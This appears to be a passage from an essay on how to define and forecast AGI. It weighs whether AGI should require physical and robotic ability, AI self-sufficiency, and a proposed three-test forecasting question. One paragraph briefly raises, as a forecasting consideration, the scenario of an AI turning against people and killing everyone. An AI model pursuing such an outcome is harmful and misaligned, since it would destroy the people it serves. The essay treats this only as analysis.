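Farming hasn't reached even the first stage. Tractors have increased harvests enormously, but none of them would run without people. Because so much of AI research is writing code, it could reach the later stages long before chip production reaches adequacy. Cotra's forecasts reflect this. In January 2026, she gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and Planned Obsolescence gives her figure for self-sufficient AI as 2.5 per cent.

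Self-sufficiency is the most serious omission for anyone worried that AI might turn against people, because a system that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. Adding a robot test to the definition of AGI wouldn't fix this, because an AI might be able to maintain a power station and still depend on people if nobody has put it in charge of one. Cotra's milestone depends on what companies have built and connected as well as on what AI can do, so forecasters need to ask about it separately.

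### Should AGI require a body?

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2026 that he thinks of AGI as AI that can improve itself, but that people who expect it to do anything a person can do are "probably" more correct. By their definition, he said, AI would "absolutely need to be able to understand and interact with the physical world" (Search Engine Journal, *Google’s Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI But Not Beyond It*). Physical ability matters under this definition mostly because of the word "anything", which includes work such as cooking and roofing.

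At a conference in Paris in 2026, Yann LeCun said there were still no domestic robots, no cars that could drive themselves everywhere, and no machine that could do what a ten-year-old can, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. Brown University (2026) reports that he considers language models essentially a dead end and wants to train AI on images, video and other data to build "world models", which predict what will happen after an action. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build them.

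However, his argument is about how systems are trained, while a definition of AGI is about how they are tested. Even if he is right that systems trained only on text will fail, a system trained on video could still communicate only in text and be judged only on that text. He also says in Gamble's *AI for the Real World* that language models cannot predict the consequences of their actions at all. That is hard to reconcile with the agent that built a simulation of its own workspace, tested its repairs there and then folded a real towel, though that agent had learned from images as well as text.

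LeCun wants to replace the concept of AGI rather than define it more strictly. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that the concept is flawed because people aren't truly general either. It proposes asking instead whether an AI can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do. Physical work would count under this proposal if it is important, as growing food surely is.

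Tan and Jaiswal reject the view that planning and reasoning belong to AGI while moving around and avoiding obstacles belong to robotics. By the same reasoning, they argue, one could remove vision and then language, until AGI meant only abstract reasoning. They add that even abstract plans depend on physical limits. A robot can't choose a route without knowing whether it will fit under a beam or whether the floor will hold its weight.

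This is a good objection to limiting the definition of AGI to text merely for convenience. It doesn't show that the definition must include movement, because a planner can work out the route in writing if given the robot's height and weight. Tan and Jaiswal also predicted that an AI wouldn't convince most careful researchers until it had operated a robot in uncontrolled surroundings for a long time. In September 2026, the heads of two large companies declared, without any such demonstration, that AGI had arrived, although researchers remained divided.

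People who oppose a physical requirement for AGI can point out that a person who becomes paralysed is no less intelligent. On this view, a body is equipment, and a machine without one is like a pianist without a piano. Someone asking whether a machine has a mind, or how well it thinks, has good reason to accept this.

But lacking equipment is different from lacking ability. The paralysed woman who drank coffee with a robot arm could do the task once she had the equipment. Many language models have been given a robot arm and still couldn't pick up a bowl. So the comparison supports lending the machine a robot before judging it, as the Metaculus question does with "appropriate actuators", but it doesn't support leaving out the test.

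Intelligence and the ability to do physical work are different things, and a single definition of AGI can't measure both. Someone paralysed from birth might be hopeless with a robot arm at first, but nobody would think them less intelligent for it. People who ask when AGI will arrive usually want to know how their work and their country will change, and that also depends on how well AI can do physical work.

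Some people would leave physical work out of the definition anyway, because automating all knowledge work would transform society by itself. Barnett's figures support this view, since the economy almost doubles even in his pessimistic case. But physical steps would still take time. As *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) points out, an AI that designed a perfect drug in seconds would have to wait years for clinical trial results. Automated desk work would matter enough to deserve its own forecast, under a name that doesn't imply all work has been automated.

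### A workshop described in words

As a compromise, a test could measure physical ability through a written version of remote control. A judge describes a workshop, and the machine types a command, such as "rotate the left screw a quarter turn." The judge or a simulator then describes the result in text. The test needs no robot, and a paralysed person could take it on equal terms.

In such a test, a machine that planned to drill through a clamp would soon learn that the drill had hit metal, and the judge could see whether it found a better plan. The test could also include surprises, such as a stripped screw, and measure how quickly the machine learned from them.

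But whoever writes the descriptions does much of the perceiving for the machine. If the judge types that the screw has gone in crooked, the machine doesn't have to detect it. Tan and Jaiswal make a related point about the phrase "a room with toys on the floor", which suggests a mess, although messiness is a matter of degree and people judge it differently. A description of every toy's position would be more exact but far too long to be useful.

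The amount of information is also a problem for touch. If each of the hand's 17,000 touch sensors gave 100 readings a second, and each reading took one token, one second of touch would take 1.7 million tokens. A judge would have to reduce this to a few words, such as "the screw feels tight", so the judge would be supplying the skill the test was meant to measure.

A written world also contains only what its author knows. If a judge didn't know that the length of a wire could stop a TEA laser from working, they would have told the machine that its laser worked. Real equipment fails for reasons that nobody has thought of, and much of the skill in physical work is finding them.

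Finally, in an exchange of messages, the physical situation doesn't change while the machine works out its reply. A computer can easily calculate where a thrown ball will land if it already has the ball's position and velocity. It is much harder to get those numbers from a camera and move a robot's hand to the right place in time. A written test is a useful measure of physical reasoning, but it can't replace a test with a robot.

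### An apprentice reads a forecast

Suppose a forecaster announces a 60 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and means by this an AI that can do any desk job. The forecaster also thinks that, if this happens, there is a 40 per cent chance that AI will by then operate ordinary robots as well as a practised person could by remote control. If that happens too, there is a 25 per cent chance that robots will be able to do skilled physical jobs in ordinary buildings without help. Assuming that each step requires the one before it, the chance of robot operation by 2030 is:

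0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

and the chance of unaided physical work is:

0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06

The forecaster's full set of invented numbers might look like this:

| | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any desk job | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| Operating ordinary robots | 24% | 60% | 80% |
| Unaided physical work | 6% | 30% | 55% |

In January 2027, a school leaver is considering a four-year apprenticeship as an electrician. They read a forecast that AGI will probably arrive by 2030, take this to mean that machines will do all work, and decide that the trade will probably be gone by the time they qualify. But the forecaster thinks there is a 94 per cent chance that robots still won't be able to do the job. If they train as a bookkeeper instead, they will have chosen the work that the forecaster expects AI to take over first.

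The forecaster's median date for unaided physical work is around 2039. A bookkeeper who hears only that date may wrongly think there is plenty of time.

Cotra warns that when people expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median wait they forecast. In this example, the wait at least triples. Robots will also be able to do a job before they commonly do it. If the first robot able to rewire an old house appeared in 2039, Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years for mass production would put robot electricians in most towns between 2049 and 2059. Cotra would expect a much shorter delay, at least in the industries that supply AI.

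### A better question

Forecasters could avoid much of this confusion by giving three dates instead of one. The question might read:

> In what year will an AI system first pass each of the tests below? Give a separate date for each test. The systems that pass need not be the same.

All three tests would follow the same rules:

1. The developer submits a finished system, including all the software around the model, before the judges choose the tasks. The system may keep any notes and programs that it writes during the test.
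2. Each test consists of 100 different tasks. A competent person does the same tasks for comparison.
3. The system passes if the judges accept at least 90 per cent as many of its results as of the person's. Where possible, the judges don't know who did the work.
4. The developer publishes a record of all human help and states whether the system received only text and whether it produced only text.

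The conditions would differ between the tests:

| | Desk work | Robot operation | Unaided physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Paid remote projects from at least 20 occupations, including live work with clients and colleagues | Household and workshop tasks with a robot that the system has never used | Repairs, cooking, cleaning and assembly in buildings that the system has never entered |
| Person for comparison | An experienced professional | A remote operator with two hours' practice on the same robot | A qualified worker using their own hands and tools |
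| Interface | An ordinary computer with standard software | Receives camera images, joint positions and force readings, and sends target positions for the hands and wheels, with no ready-made skills | Any robots and control software that the developer submits |
| Speed | No slower than the professional | At most twice the operator's time, and the clock never stops | At most twice the worker's time |
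| Human help | Only what a client would normally tell a contractor | People may tidy up between tasks but not during them | None, including repairs, charging and remote advice |

The desk-work test has to be broader than existing ones. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) measures how well AI completes remote projects, but it leaves out work that involves dealing with the client, such as tutoring, and work that involves managing a team. An AI with a perfect score might still be worse than people at much remote work.

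In the robot-operation test, the person and the AI use the same robot, so the AI isn't penalized for the hardware's limits. If the robot's fingers are too clumsy to thread a needle, the person fails too. The test bans ready-made skills, so a system can't pass by starting a program someone else wrote for the task. The robot's own controller may still keep it upright and move its hands to the chosen positions, so a model that needs a few seconds to write each command might manage tasks that don't require quick reactions.

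Many robot experiments have used only ten attempts, and a test that short could let an AI pass by luck. Suppose the person succeeds at every task and the AI succeeds at 80 per cent of them on average. The AI would have about a 38 per cent chance of reaching the pass mark with ten tasks, but less than a 1 per cent chance with 100.

Somebody would have to pay for the tests, and the third would be expensive. Unless someone arranged to run it, the answer would depend on when a laboratory found the time, as may already be happening with the Atari game in the "weakly general" question. Running the tests on a fixed date every year would solve that problem and show how far each system had fallen short.

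The gaps between the three dates would also help show what had been holding robots back. If AI passes the robot-operation test soon after the desk-work test, Binder and Cotra are probably right that robots mainly lacked intelligence. If years then go by before any system passes the third test, the delay is more likely due to the hardware problems Brooks and Lee expect, hands that can't feel and motors that wear out.
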